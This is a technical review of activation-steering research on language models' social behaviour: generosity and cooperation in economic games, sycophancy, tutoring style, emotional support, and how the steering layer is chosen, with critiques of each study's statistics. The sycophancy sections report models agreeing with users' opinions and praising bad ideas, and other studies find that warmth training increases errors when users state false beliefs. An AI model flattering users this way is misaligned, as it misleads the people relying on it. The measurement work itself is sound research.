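The way Sun and Zhang made the vectors probably contributes to this. They averaged the activations over every token of an answer, and most of those tokens explain the decision instead of stating it. The vectors may therefore mostly capture the way forgiving people write. Talk of rebuilding trust also implies that someone has broken it, so the forgiving language could draw attention to the betrayal and make a small transfer seem sensible.

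The ratings are even weaker evidence because GPT-4.1-mini both helped select the examples used to build the vector and rated the steered replies, a circularity that Sun and Zhang acknowledge. If the vector separates texts that GPT-4.1-mini classifies as forgiving from other texts, adding it should raise GPT-4.1-mini's ratings regardless of how it affects the choices.

A less forgiving choice can still show better judgement. In the partner game, the less forgiving choice was to pick the candidate who had returned a fair share in eight of ten past games over the one who had done so in only two.

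### Separate vectors for the self and for others

Sun and Zhang also made vectors for what the model expects of other people. To make them, they instructed Qwen to assume that others are generous or selfish, forgiving or unforgiving. In the games for these vectors, the model had to predict how much the other player would give it, instead of deciding how much to give.

The expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own conduct did. Qwen therefore seems to represent "I am generous" and "others are generous" in partly different ways. Sun and Zhang compared the vectors only on predictions and don't report whether the expectation vectors also change what the model itself gives.

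That experiment would be worth doing because it could show whether steering changes what a model expects of others or how much it cares about them. If the model only expects more generosity from others, it should invest more in the Trust Game but give the same amount as before in the Dictator Game. If it cares more about others, it should also give more in the Dictator Game.

Even so, an expectation vector raises the model's expectations of every partner. It resembles the "think" vector in OLMo 2, which pushed the model toward the outdated answer regardless of what the character had seen. Better social reasoning would adjust expectations to how generous each partner has been.

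### Steering the effect of a persona

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) asked whether steering could change how much a character's gender affects giving. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played a Dictator Game with $20 to give while taking the role of a man or woman aged 20 to 60. Ma took the difference between the average activations for female and male characters and removed the parts that overlapped with age and the other conditions. Ma then projected the remainder onto the direction that separates giving $10 from giving nothing, and used the result as the steering vector.

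Ma ran 1,000 games at each of 1,891 settings (61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers). In 320 settings, gender had a statistically significant effect on whether the model gave anything. In 315 of these, female characters gave more often, even when the strength was negative. The correlation between the strength and the size of the gender effect was below 0.05. Ma acknowledges the lack of a clear pattern but still concludes that one can pick a setting to get an effect of the desired size.

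Chance could explain these results even if steering had no effect. Female characters already gave slightly more often in the unsteered games, though the coefficient of 0.211 was not statistically significant. If the true value were 0.211 in every setting, about a fifth of experiments of this size would reach significance by chance, nearly all in the positive direction. The observed share was 17%. In that case, a setting chosen for its large effect would probably not show one when rerun.

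The design may also have made an effect unlikely. The published formula adds the same vector in every game, whatever the character's gender. This would shift the results for male and female characters in the same direction and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged.

After each decision in the Dictator Game, Ma asked the model how much money each player now had, and it answered correctly in only 57.1% of the unsteered games. If a model can't correctly report how the money was divided, the amount it gives is weak evidence of its preferences. This also matters for the other Dictator Game experiments, though Zhang and colleagues used the same model with a simpler prompt, so its error rate may have been lower there.

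### Emotions in MetaSteer

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained small adapters on the attention matrices of six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Like CoSToM, the adapters change how the model processes its input instead of adding a fixed vector. They were trained on many concepts, then tested on steering towards concepts they had not seen.

Jafari and colleagues steered each model towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, and measured its gifts in the Dictator Game, its offers in the Ultimatum Game and how often it accepted offers as the responder. This gave 15 combinations of emotion and role. A model earned two points for each combination in which its behaviour changed in the same direction as people's, one point for an ambiguous change and none for the opposite change.

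| Model | Reference method | MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 17 |

MetaSteer scored higher than the reference method in five of the six models, but the reference method averaged only 15.2 points out of 30, and a model that moved in a random direction each time would average 15. Four of MetaSteer's six scores are also close to chance. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B did noticeably better, and even 22 points is less than two standard deviations above chance if the 15 results are independent.

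The scoring also does not account for the size of each change, so a model whose gifts rose by a dollar would get the same two points as one whose gifts doubled.

### Changed preferences or better reasoning

When steering makes a model give more in the Dictator Game, it has at most changed how much weight the model puts on the other person's payoff. The recipient does nothing, so the model has no beliefs or intentions to work out, and giving more is not better social reasoning.

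Some evidence suggests that such a preference can be more than a response to particular words. Cook and colleagues built vectors from prompts about a currency trade, in which the model was either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". The same vectors changed how much Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 gave in an ordinary Dictator Game. Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) normally gave nothing but moved towards an even split at extreme steering strengths. Instructions can also shift these choices. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares persona prompts with steering in lottery and ultimatum games.

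The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a more sceptical picture. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found one direction v in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that controlled the choice. Instead of adding a multiple of v, they set the amount of v in the state to a fixed value c:

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v

The steering vector v has length one. Steering with v at layer 22, only at the last token, raised the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent.

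The direction v does not increase cooperation in every game. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but either can play safe by hunting a hare. Steering with v towards cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma made the model more likely to choose the hare. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their procedure on new prompts, it produced a different direction that had little effect on the choice.

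The names of the options strongly affected cooperation even without steering. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of the standard game. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the options "Circle" and "Square" but kept the payoff structure, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. The models had apparently been responding more to the word "Cooperate" than to the payoffs. Repeating the steering experiments with neutral labels would show whether a vector changes how a model responds to the payoffs or to the wording.

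A test of social reasoning would also need choices that depend on the other player. One of Sun and Zhang's situations comes close to this. The model divides $100 between two Trust Games, one with a partner who has always returned half of the tripled money and one with a partner who has returned nothing. It can expect $1.50 back for each dollar it sends to the first partner and nothing from the second. A more generous or trusting model might send more to both, while a model that reasoned better about the partners would send more to the first and less to the second. Similarly, a model that tracks beliefs has to answer both versions of Noor's story correctly.

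## Steering manner and attitude in conversation

Steering can also change how readily a model agrees with the person it is talking to, how much it encourages them, and how much sympathy it expresses. A model can do all of this without working out anything about the person. Steering has often changed the wording of single replies, but there is little good evidence that it improves whole conversations.

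### Agreeing with the user

Panickssery and colleagues built their sycophancy vector from 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which users describe themselves and ask which of two opinions the model shares. In one, a Sikh user asks whether the model thinks Sikh teachings are essential for spiritual fulfilment or are one path among several. As in their other pairs, the two prompts for each question differ only in the final answer letter.

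A single answer letter can carry information about manner because the model goes on to justify it. When the researchers made Llama 2 7B Chat continue from the flattering answer, it wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree" and argued for that view. The vector therefore comes from a point where the model is about to agree or qualify its answer.

This may be why the vector worked better on free text than on the kind of question it came from:

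| Llama 2 7B Chat, steered at layer 13 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sycophantic option | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4's sycophancy rating of free text (0 to 10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

On multiple-choice questions, adding and subtracting the vector both reduced sycophancy, as they did in the 13B model. In free-text answers, adding and subtracting it moved the rating in opposite directions, although every rating stayed near the bottom of the scale. The effect is easier to see at α = ±2. When told that people should eat only dessert, the model called this a great idea with the vector added and warned about sugar with the vector subtracted.

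The vector had a small effect on accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the right answer an average probability of 0.60 without steering, 0.62 with the vector subtracted and 0.57 with it added. All of these tests used single replies. The researchers checked GPT-4's ratings themselves, reading only a sample.

Later work has produced much larger reductions. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, in one case from 96.1% to 25.1% in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct. The paper also reports that steering helped most where sycophancy was worst, but this is partly because lower rates have less room to fall.

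A lower sycophancy score doesn't show that the model has become better at judging when to agree. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured agreement with both sides of each question. On evenly balanced opinions, steering cut agreement with one side by 92% and with the other by 75%, which is desirable if the model had been agreeing with everyone. But it also cut agreement with correct statements of fact by 20%, so the vector seems to have encoded disagreement in general. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) is consistent with this interpretation. It found that ready-made role-playing vectors rivalled a purpose-built CAA vector at reducing sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models.

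### One direction for 21 tutors

A teacher's manner is harder than agreement to define and to express as pairs of opposite answers. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) therefore learned a steering vector from what real tutors wrote. They used nearly 2,000 text conversations between 21 tutors and their students on an online mathematics platform. Some tutors praised students and explained each step, while others sent a few words at a time.

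They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data from all the tutors so that it writes like an average tutor. For each point in a dialogue, they paired the real tutor's reply t with the average model's reply t̄. Finally, they trained one vector v, shared by all the tutors, and a positive strength δᵢ for each tutor i. The strengths must average 1.

For any reply y, let R(y) be the amount by which steering raises its log-probability:

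R(y) = log P(y | h + δᵢv) − log P(y | h)

Training minimises

L = −log σ( β [R(t) − R(t̄)] )

where σ is the same squashing function that a probe uses and β, here 1, sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when steering makes the real tutor's reply more likely relative to the average one. A vector with no effect would give a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Lee and colleagues reached 0.543 on their validation dialogues.

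This is preference optimisation. With CAA, the experimenter computes a vector and then tests what it does, whereas here training starts from a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it according to its effect on the two replies. Training can find a useful direction that averaging would miss, but it will also pick up any other difference between the two sets of replies, such as length. The loss sums log-probabilities over every token, so long tutor replies count for more, and Lee and colleagues found that full-strength steering made the model write too much. They therefore added the usual overall strength α when generating text, so the model continues from h + αδᵢv.

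They steered at layer 32, the last layer of the model, and at every token position, a procedure they took from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors. If they added the vector to that layer's output, as is usual, only a rescaling and the unembedding matrix U remain. Writing r for the rescaling factor, the scores for the next token are

U(h + αδᵢv) / r = Uh / r + αδᵢUv / r

The last term favours the same tokens whatever the student has said. The context still affects which of those tokens are plausible, but the vector might contain little more than a preference for certain words, emojis and punctuation.

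Lee and colleagues compared the steered and average replies with what the tutor had really written, using similarity of meaning (1 would be identical) and the preferences of a judge model, Prometheus. These are the results at full strength:

| Part of the dialogue | Similarity, average model | Similarity, steered | Judge prefers steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 0.392 | 0.321 | 57.1% |
| Middle 80% | 0.385 | 0.426 | 58.7% |
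| Last 10% | 0.330 | 0.349 | 56.4% |

Steering reduced similarity in the opening turns, which are mostly greetings. At α = 0.5, the strength Lee and colleagues chose for their printed examples, the judge preferred the steered reply only 53.9% of the time.

Little of this gain is likely to be specific to each tutor. The values behind the strengths have a standard deviation of 0.106, so a typical tutor's δᵢ is within about 10% of the average. Raising α by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, added only about two points to the judge's preference, so a 10% difference between tutors can hardly matter. Steering also pushes every tutor in the same direction, because δᵢ is always positive. Most of the gain must come from the shared vector, which may capture how human tutors' writing differs from a fine-tuned model's. Swapping δᵢ between tutors would show whether the individual strengths contribute anything.

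The study doesn't test whether the style lasts, because the model wrote each reply from the real conversation and never had to continue from its own earlier replies. No person rated the results, and the objective rewards resemblance to a tutor whether or not the tutoring is good. In one printed example, a student working out (1 + 3 × 4) / 2 suggests dividing 12 by 2, which leaves out the 1. The unsteered model replied that both operations were needed, while the steered model replied "Yes" with a thumbs-up.

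### Emotional support over several turns

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, let the steered model continue its own conversations and asked people to rate the results. They built a vector for emotional support from at least 11 supportive texts and 11 dismissive ones, and added it to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, over the last 15 tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct played a friend with a problem. Llama replied twice in each conversation, and the researchers steered both replies, one or neither.

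Three raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 for content, fit with the conversation, emotional tone and naturalness, without knowing which replies had been steered. The table gives the overall averages for the emotional conversations.

| Steered replies | Items rated | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 38 | 3.44 |
| First only | 20 | 3.37 |
| Second only | 20 | 3.16 |
| Neither | 24 | 3.08 |
| Neither, with a prompt asking for support | 10 | 3.21 |

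The conditions ranked as expected if steering worked, but no difference between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In single replies the gap was wider, at 3.53 with steering and 2.54 without, but with only 13 unsteered replies it was not significant after correction either.

Chebrolu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effects grow over a conversation, with polite language increasing about twentyfold, but their own control contradicts this. A sentiment classifier rated 33% of replies positive in the baseline and about 78% whether they steered both replies or neither. Expressions of gratitude rose from 19% to between 64% and 68% in the same two conditions. Something about the simulated conversations made the replies more positive, and steering added almost nothing.

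They also suggest that one steered reply can set a tone that persists, because conversations with only the first reply steered scored highest for naturalness. These scored 3.88, compared with 3.19 for unsteered conversations, but the difference was not significant even before correction. Scoring the second reply in those conversations separately would test for a lasting effect.

Some steered replies expressed warmth that didn't fit the conversation. When a friend mentioned going sledding with roommates, the model answered, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Other replies repeated an earlier line word for word or invented an unrelated story.

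Better evidence that the effect of steering persists comes from a much larger model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be dismissive, then steered it towards compassion. Another copy of the model played a distressed user in 40 conversations of ten turns each. According to the judge model GPT-oss-120B, compassion recovered and stayed high throughout. No human rated these conversations. The experiment shows that steering can undo an instruction to be dismissive, but not that it can make an ordinary assistant more supportive.

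With a fixed vector, the replies became less coherent over the ten turns and repeated themselves more. Herbster and colleagues had fewer problems with a method that leaves a token alone if its activation is already on the compassionate side of a threshold m. Otherwise, the activation moves across the threshold in proportion to how far it fell short:

h′ = h + 2α(m − h·v)v  if h·v < m

Here v is a unit vector, and α = 1 reflects the activation across the threshold. The method stops steering once a reply is compassionate enough.

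Repetition is a risk in long conversations, because each steered reply becomes part of the input for the next. Once a phrase promoted by the vector appears in the history, the history and the vector both make the model more likely to use it again. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts from a general benchmark. Over 20 turns, the share of CAA-steered replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, which the paper attributes to repetition loops. With the paper's proposed method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%, so a decline as large as CAA's is not inherent to steering.

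### Warmth and honest disagreement

A supportive assistant sometimes has to tell an upset person that they are mistaken. Neither set of emotional conversations tested this. Herbster and colleagues' judge scored compassion and coherence. Chebrolu and colleagues asked their raters about factual accuracy but dropped those scores because the raters disagreed too much with each other.

Fine-tuning studies suggest that making a model warmer may reduce its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warm versions of several models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated false beliefs, and 12.1 points more when users also expressed emotion. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) ran controls with the same training data and attributed much of the decline to the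 data rather than to the warm rewriting, but it also found that reinforcement learning for empathy weakened factual recall.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy made replies much less warm. Adding a warmth vector at the same time did not make up for the loss, even after the part that overlapped with sycophancy had been removed. Adding one vector and subtracting another may therefore not produce a model that is kind and disagrees honestly.

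### Inferring, acting and sounding

The example of the student who left out the 1 shows why we can learn little about social reasoning from a score for manner. A tutor could respond to that mistake in three ways, and each needs a different test. The replies in the table are invented.

| What the model does | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Infers a mental state | Identifies that the student has forgotten the 1 | Compare with a known answer |
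| Acts on the inference | "What happened to the 1?" | See whether the reply addresses the student's actual mistake |
| Sounds as if it has inferred something | "I can see why this one is confusing." | Rate the wording |

A model can do any one of these without the others. The question about the 1 contains no sympathetic words, and the last reply would suit almost any student with almost any problem.

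Research on empathy often measures wording and treats it as a sign of understanding. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built separate CAA vectors for acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored each component from 0 to 2. The vectors interfered with one another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the question vector raised the question score by 0.57 but lowered the acknowledgement score by 0.225.

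Interpretation is the component closest to inferring a mental state, and its result depended on the scorer. Steering Mistral-7B-Instruct at α = 2 raised the score from 0.24 to 1.60 according to a trained classifier, but only from 1.75 to 1.90 according to GPT-5-mini, whose initial score left little room for an increase. Neither scorer had information about what the person really felt, so a confident but wrong interpretation could still score well.

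Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, tested whether such scores can detect understanding, using 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. The classifier could not reliably tell the paired replies apart, so its flat scores under steering do not show whether understanding changed. Warmth was easier to measure. A vector for emotional resonance raised Qwen2.5-7B's warmth score by 0.29, about 26% of the difference in score between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The corresponding figures were 8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4% for Gemma-2-9B. It is unclear whether readers would notice these increases, because six volunteers did little better than chance at picking the warmer reply in test pairs with a known answer. All of these tests used single replies.

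Negotiations have outcomes, which makes it easier to tell whether steering changes what a model does or only how it speaks. Chebrolu and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B while it played a buyer bargaining for second-hand goods over two turns. Steering raised the share of buyers who expressed gratitude from 18% to 51%, and the share who made indirect requests from 12% to 45%. It had no statistically significant effect on how often the two sides reached a deal or on the price.

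## How the layer is chosen

Researchers have no agreed way of choosing a layer. In the experiments on conversation, Lee and colleagues added their tutoring vector at the last of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, while Chebrolu and colleagues added their emotional-support vector at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, a nearly identical model. Several methods published in 2026 outperform simple rules of thumb, but mostly by modest amounts, and none was tested on social reasoning.

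### Searching, probing, patching and habit

The most direct approach is to steer at each layer in turn and keep the one that works best on held-out examples, as Panickssery and colleagues did with Llama 2. This measures the effect the experimenter wants but takes many runs. Testing 40 layers at three strengths on 200 stories, each in two versions, takes 48,000 runs. The result also holds only for that model, vector and kind of prompt.

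In *CogSteer*, Wang, Pan and colleagues used data on human reading to narrow the search for a layer. They correlated the time readers spend looking at each word with the activations at each layer of GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. The correlation peaked in the middle third of the layers, so they searched only there. They then trained a small adapter at the chosen layer, which was layer 14 of 32 for most tasks in Llama2-7B. On a set of language-understanding tests, this adapter averaged 80.5, compared with 78.7 for adapters at every layer. In GPT-2 Large, the single adapter scored slightly lower than adapters at every layer, 75.8 against 77.1. None of the tasks was social, and the procedure would miss a better layer outside the middle third.

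Probing chooses a layer without steered runs. The experimenter runs the model once per example, records the activations at every layer, trains a probe on each layer's activations, and picks the layer whose probe is most accurate. This doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

Patching each layer in turn shows where the activations affect the answer, but it takes one run per layer for each pair of prompts, or more if the experimenter also varies the token position. A patch also transfers a whole activation from one prompt, so a fixed vector at the same layer may not have the same effect.

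Steering in the middle of the network by habit requires no testing to choose a layer. *Steering Llama 2* and later work give some support to this choice for broad behaviours, but it can fail completely for factual answers. Sometimes the available tools limit the choice. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-27B existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34, so the experimenters could not steer at their planned depth.

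### The best of 40 layers

Any search that uses the same examples to choose the layer and to report the score can inflate that score, and this may affect the belief study. Suppose a vector only makes a model answer 200 two-choice stories at random, so that the expected score at any one layer is 50%. If the experimenter tries 40 layers and their results are independent, the best layer will score about 57.6% on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level.

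A useless vector has therefore gained almost eight points. On 200 new stories, the same layer would be expected to score 50% again.

If the scores of any two layers had a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain would fall to about 3.8 points. A larger test would also reduce the expected gain, to 3.4 points with 1,000 stories and independent layers.

The remedy is to choose the layer and strength on one set of stories and report the score on another. With BigToM, the two sets should come from different templates.

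Researchers can also bias a result by choosing between just two layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studies how models correct themselves during steering. The researchers tried layers 22 and 34 in Gemma-2-27B and kept layer 22 because it produced more self-correction. They also moved the intervention in Llama-3.3-70B to layer 33 after getting better results there. They acknowledge that such choices could introduce bias, although they settled on layer 33 before running their main experiments.

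### The social studies on one scale

Dividing a layer's number by the model's total number of layers gives its relative depth, which can be compared across models. The comparison is approximate because some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts the relative depth by up to four percentage points in these models.

| Study and model | Target | Layer | Depth | What the figure marks |
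|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Speakers' mental states | 0–3 of 32 | 0–9% | Where an untrained decoder answers best |
| Chebrolu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Emotional support | 2 of 32 | 6% | Where they steered |
| Bortoletto and colleagues, Llama-2-13B-chat | Characters' beliefs | 12 of 40 | 30% | Best steering score |
| Panickssery and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat | Sycophancy and other behaviours | 13 of 32 | 41% | Largest steering effects |
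| Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Characters' beliefs | 33–51 of 80 | 41–64% | Where patching can switch the answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Altruism | about 20 of 32 | 63% | Where relevant features are most common |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Cooperation | 22 of 32 | 69% | Where they steered |
| Sun and Zhang, Qwen2.5-7B | Altruism | 20 of 28 | 71% | Where they steered |
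| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tutors' style | 32 of 32 | 100% | Where they steered |

Model size cannot explain the spread, because 8-billion-parameter Llama models appear at both ends. The targets and measurements differ. Only the figures for Llama-2-13B-chat and Llama 2 7B Chat come from comparing steering effects across layers. Zhang and colleagues steered at nearly every layer, not only around layer 20.

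The similar depths used in the two altruism studies, 63% and 71%, are weak evidence that altruism is located at a particular depth in the network. *Steer Like the LLM* also steers Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 for evil and sycophancy, so that layer may suit many traits in that model, or researchers may be reusing it.

In the belief studies, Llama-3-70B-Instruct brings in information about who can see whom at layers 24 to 31, 30–39% of the way through the model. Steering worked best at 30% in Llama-2-13B-chat. If the smaller model processes this information at similar depths, the steering vector was added just as the model was computing what the character knew. However, the models come from different generations, and nobody has traced this mechanism in Llama-2-13B-chat.

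### Readable, transferable and steerable

A property is readable at a layer if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is transferable if copying an activation into another run changes the answer accordingly, and steerable if adding one fixed vector shifts the answer in the intended direction on many prompts. A property can meet any one of these conditions at a layer without meeting the others.

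Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the second is 1 if Noor saw the milk being swapped and −1 if she did not. A probe can read the second number perfectly, but if the later layers use only the first, adding to the second does not change the model's output.

Patching may work where a fixed vector fails. An activation from a story about orange juice could make the model answer "orange juice" in Noor's story, because it carries information about that drink. A vector averaged over stories about dozens of drinks would keep little information about any one of them. At the last layer, however, a vector for the word "oat" could change the answer to every story, even if the activation contained no information about what Noor believed.

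*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested MDLM, a diffusion language model that fills in masked text over several passes. A probe was most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, where it produced a swing of 74 percentage points. SEDD, a model with the same architecture but a different training objective, had no such mismatch. Steering it at layers 8 to 10 produced a swing of 91 points, compared with 39 at layers 5 to 7. The best layer for steering therefore depends on a model's training objective as well as its architecture.

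CoSToM's tracing tests whether an untrained decoder can use an activation that has probably moved to a different layer, so its results favoring layers 0 to 3 don't conflict with successful steering at layer 12 or 20.

### Reading the answer before the last layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looks for layers where the correct answer is already visible. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix U only to the final state. Billa applies it to the state at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and calculates

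A(l) = share of prompts for which U·norm(hₗ) gives the correct token the highest score

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before U. The rule is to steer at the layer with the highest A. This requires one unsteered run per prompt and about 10% more computation. Billa estimates that trying every layer of a 32-layer model would take 30 times as much computation.

A vector that passes through the later layers largely unchanged should raise the logits of the tokens that the unembedding matrix U associates with it. If applying U to a layer's activations already gives the answer, a vector from that layer is more likely to raise the right token's logit.

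Billa tested this on prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". The table shows how much steering raised the probability of a target token in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0.

| Task | Best layer found by search | Highest A | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes, such as opposites | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
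| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The rule almost always matched the search, while steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. For example, a vector for Paris made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris" when applied at layer 22, but left the text unchanged at layer 13. But always steering at layer 24 did nearly as well as the rule. The gain over layer 24 was zero on three tasks and at most 0.018 on the others.

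The geography result also depends on excluding the last layer, where Billa considers the readings unreliable. Without that exclusion, the rule picks layer 25, which has only 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

The comparison with trained probes is less informative than it looks. The probes exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, which Billa attributes to how easy it is to separate two groups in 2,304 dimensions. But only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate these from the rest, as the description suggests, always guessing "not November" would have scored 98%, and choosing a layer by probe accuracy would be close to choosing at random. A probe trained on balanced groups might have done better.

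Billa also used A to predict which concepts a vector can steer. Across 24 concept pairs, such as Europe and Asia, the rank correlation between the highest A and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. The correlation is this high partly because concepts with an A near zero hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with an A above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models.

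This method may work poorly for social reasoning. In the models Billa tested, A stayed at zero for roughly the first 70–80% of the layers. If the same is true of Llama-2-13B-chat, the rule would exclude layer 12, where steering produced the strongest BigToM result. A vector added that early can change what later layers compute, and the logit lens cannot detect this. Generosity and emotional support also have no single correct token. For refusal, Billa based the layer recommendation on how well each layer separated harmful from harmless requests, which is closer to probing.

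### A separate layer for each prompt

The best layer may also differ between prompts, so a single layer may not suit them all. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows this with a toy model that has a vocabulary of four words. Steering at its first layer helps with two of the words and makes the other two worse, while steering at its second layer does the reverse.

They then tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, moral views and AI risk. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the target behaviour:

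m = log P(target answer) − log P(other answer)

They calculated m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

Their method has three stages:

1. For each training question, try every layer and record the one with the highest steerability.
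2. Turn the question into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, and train a small network to predict the recorded layer from it.
3. For a new question, add the usual steering vector at the layer the network predicts.

The comparison with a fixed layer is fair, because the fixed layer came from a search for each behaviour. With CAA vectors, choosing a layer for each question raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, gains of 19% and 12%. The share of questions with a positive slope rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

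Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by 55% and 86%. These are upper limits, because finding that layer requires steering the model on the question and knowing which answer counts as correct. The network captured only part of this gain, but it could improve on the fixed layer without picking the best one, because even the third-best layer for a question did better on average.

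The gain was much larger in Qwen3-32B, where steerability with CAA rose from 0.23 to 0.99. The fixed layer had barely worked in that model, with a positive slope on only 52% of questions. Gadgil and colleagues also report gains on longer answers about truthfulness and safety. The average truthfulness scores with CAA are identical for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat before and after the change, so that comparison needs checking.

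None of these questions requires the model to work out what someone else thinks. Using the method on Noor's story would also create a problem, because the training labels depend on the correct answer and the network takes the whole prompt as input. The network could learn to choose a layer that promotes "oat" when Noor missed the swap and one that promotes "almond" when she saw it. Both scores would rise, but the added network, not the language model, would be working out the answer.

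Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) point out in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* that the methods able to find the best layers for a prompt do so by scoring the candidates against the correct answer, which isn't available in ordinary use. Their system therefore includes a classifier that predicts which way to steer. In a false-belief task, that classifier would have to decide whether Noor saw the swap, which is the reasoning the experiment is supposed to test.

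Choosing the best layer for each story after the fact would be even more misleading. If steering at each of 40 layers gave an independent random answer to a two-choice question, at least one answer would almost certainly be right, so accuracy would be close to 100% without any belief tracking.

### The shape of the differences

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, choose layers without any test runs, using only the examples that produced the steering vector. For each contrast pair i, they rescale the activations at a layer and subtract one from the other:

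δᵢ = a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)

At each layer, every difference is a point in the activation space. A minimum spanning tree connects all the points with the shortest possible set of lines. The steering vector is applied at the layer whose tree has the greatest total length.

Suppose three pairs have the rescaled differences (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) at one layer, and (3, 0), (3, 0.1) and (3, 0.2) at another. The tree lengths are 2 and 0.2, so TopoSteer picks the first layer, where the pairs disagree more. This is surprising because CAA averages the differences, so one might expect it to work best where they agree. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, gives higher scores to layers where the positive and negative examples are well separated and the differences point the same way.

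Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two approaches can rank layers in opposite orders. If the examples become more varied while the group averages stay the same, the tree gets longer and LayerNavigator's measure of separation falls. The proof doesn't show which ranking leads to better steering, so the case for TopoSteer depends on experiments.

These tests covered six personas, including conscientiousness and alliance building, in five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. None of them used one fixed layer as a baseline. The closest baseline was a random layer from the middle third of the network. With one steered layer, TopoSteer raised the average probability of the target answer by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points over this baseline. The largest gain was in Llama-3-8B, where the probability was 77.6% without steering, 80.0% with a random layer, 81.3% with LayerNavigator and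 83.4% with TopoSteer.

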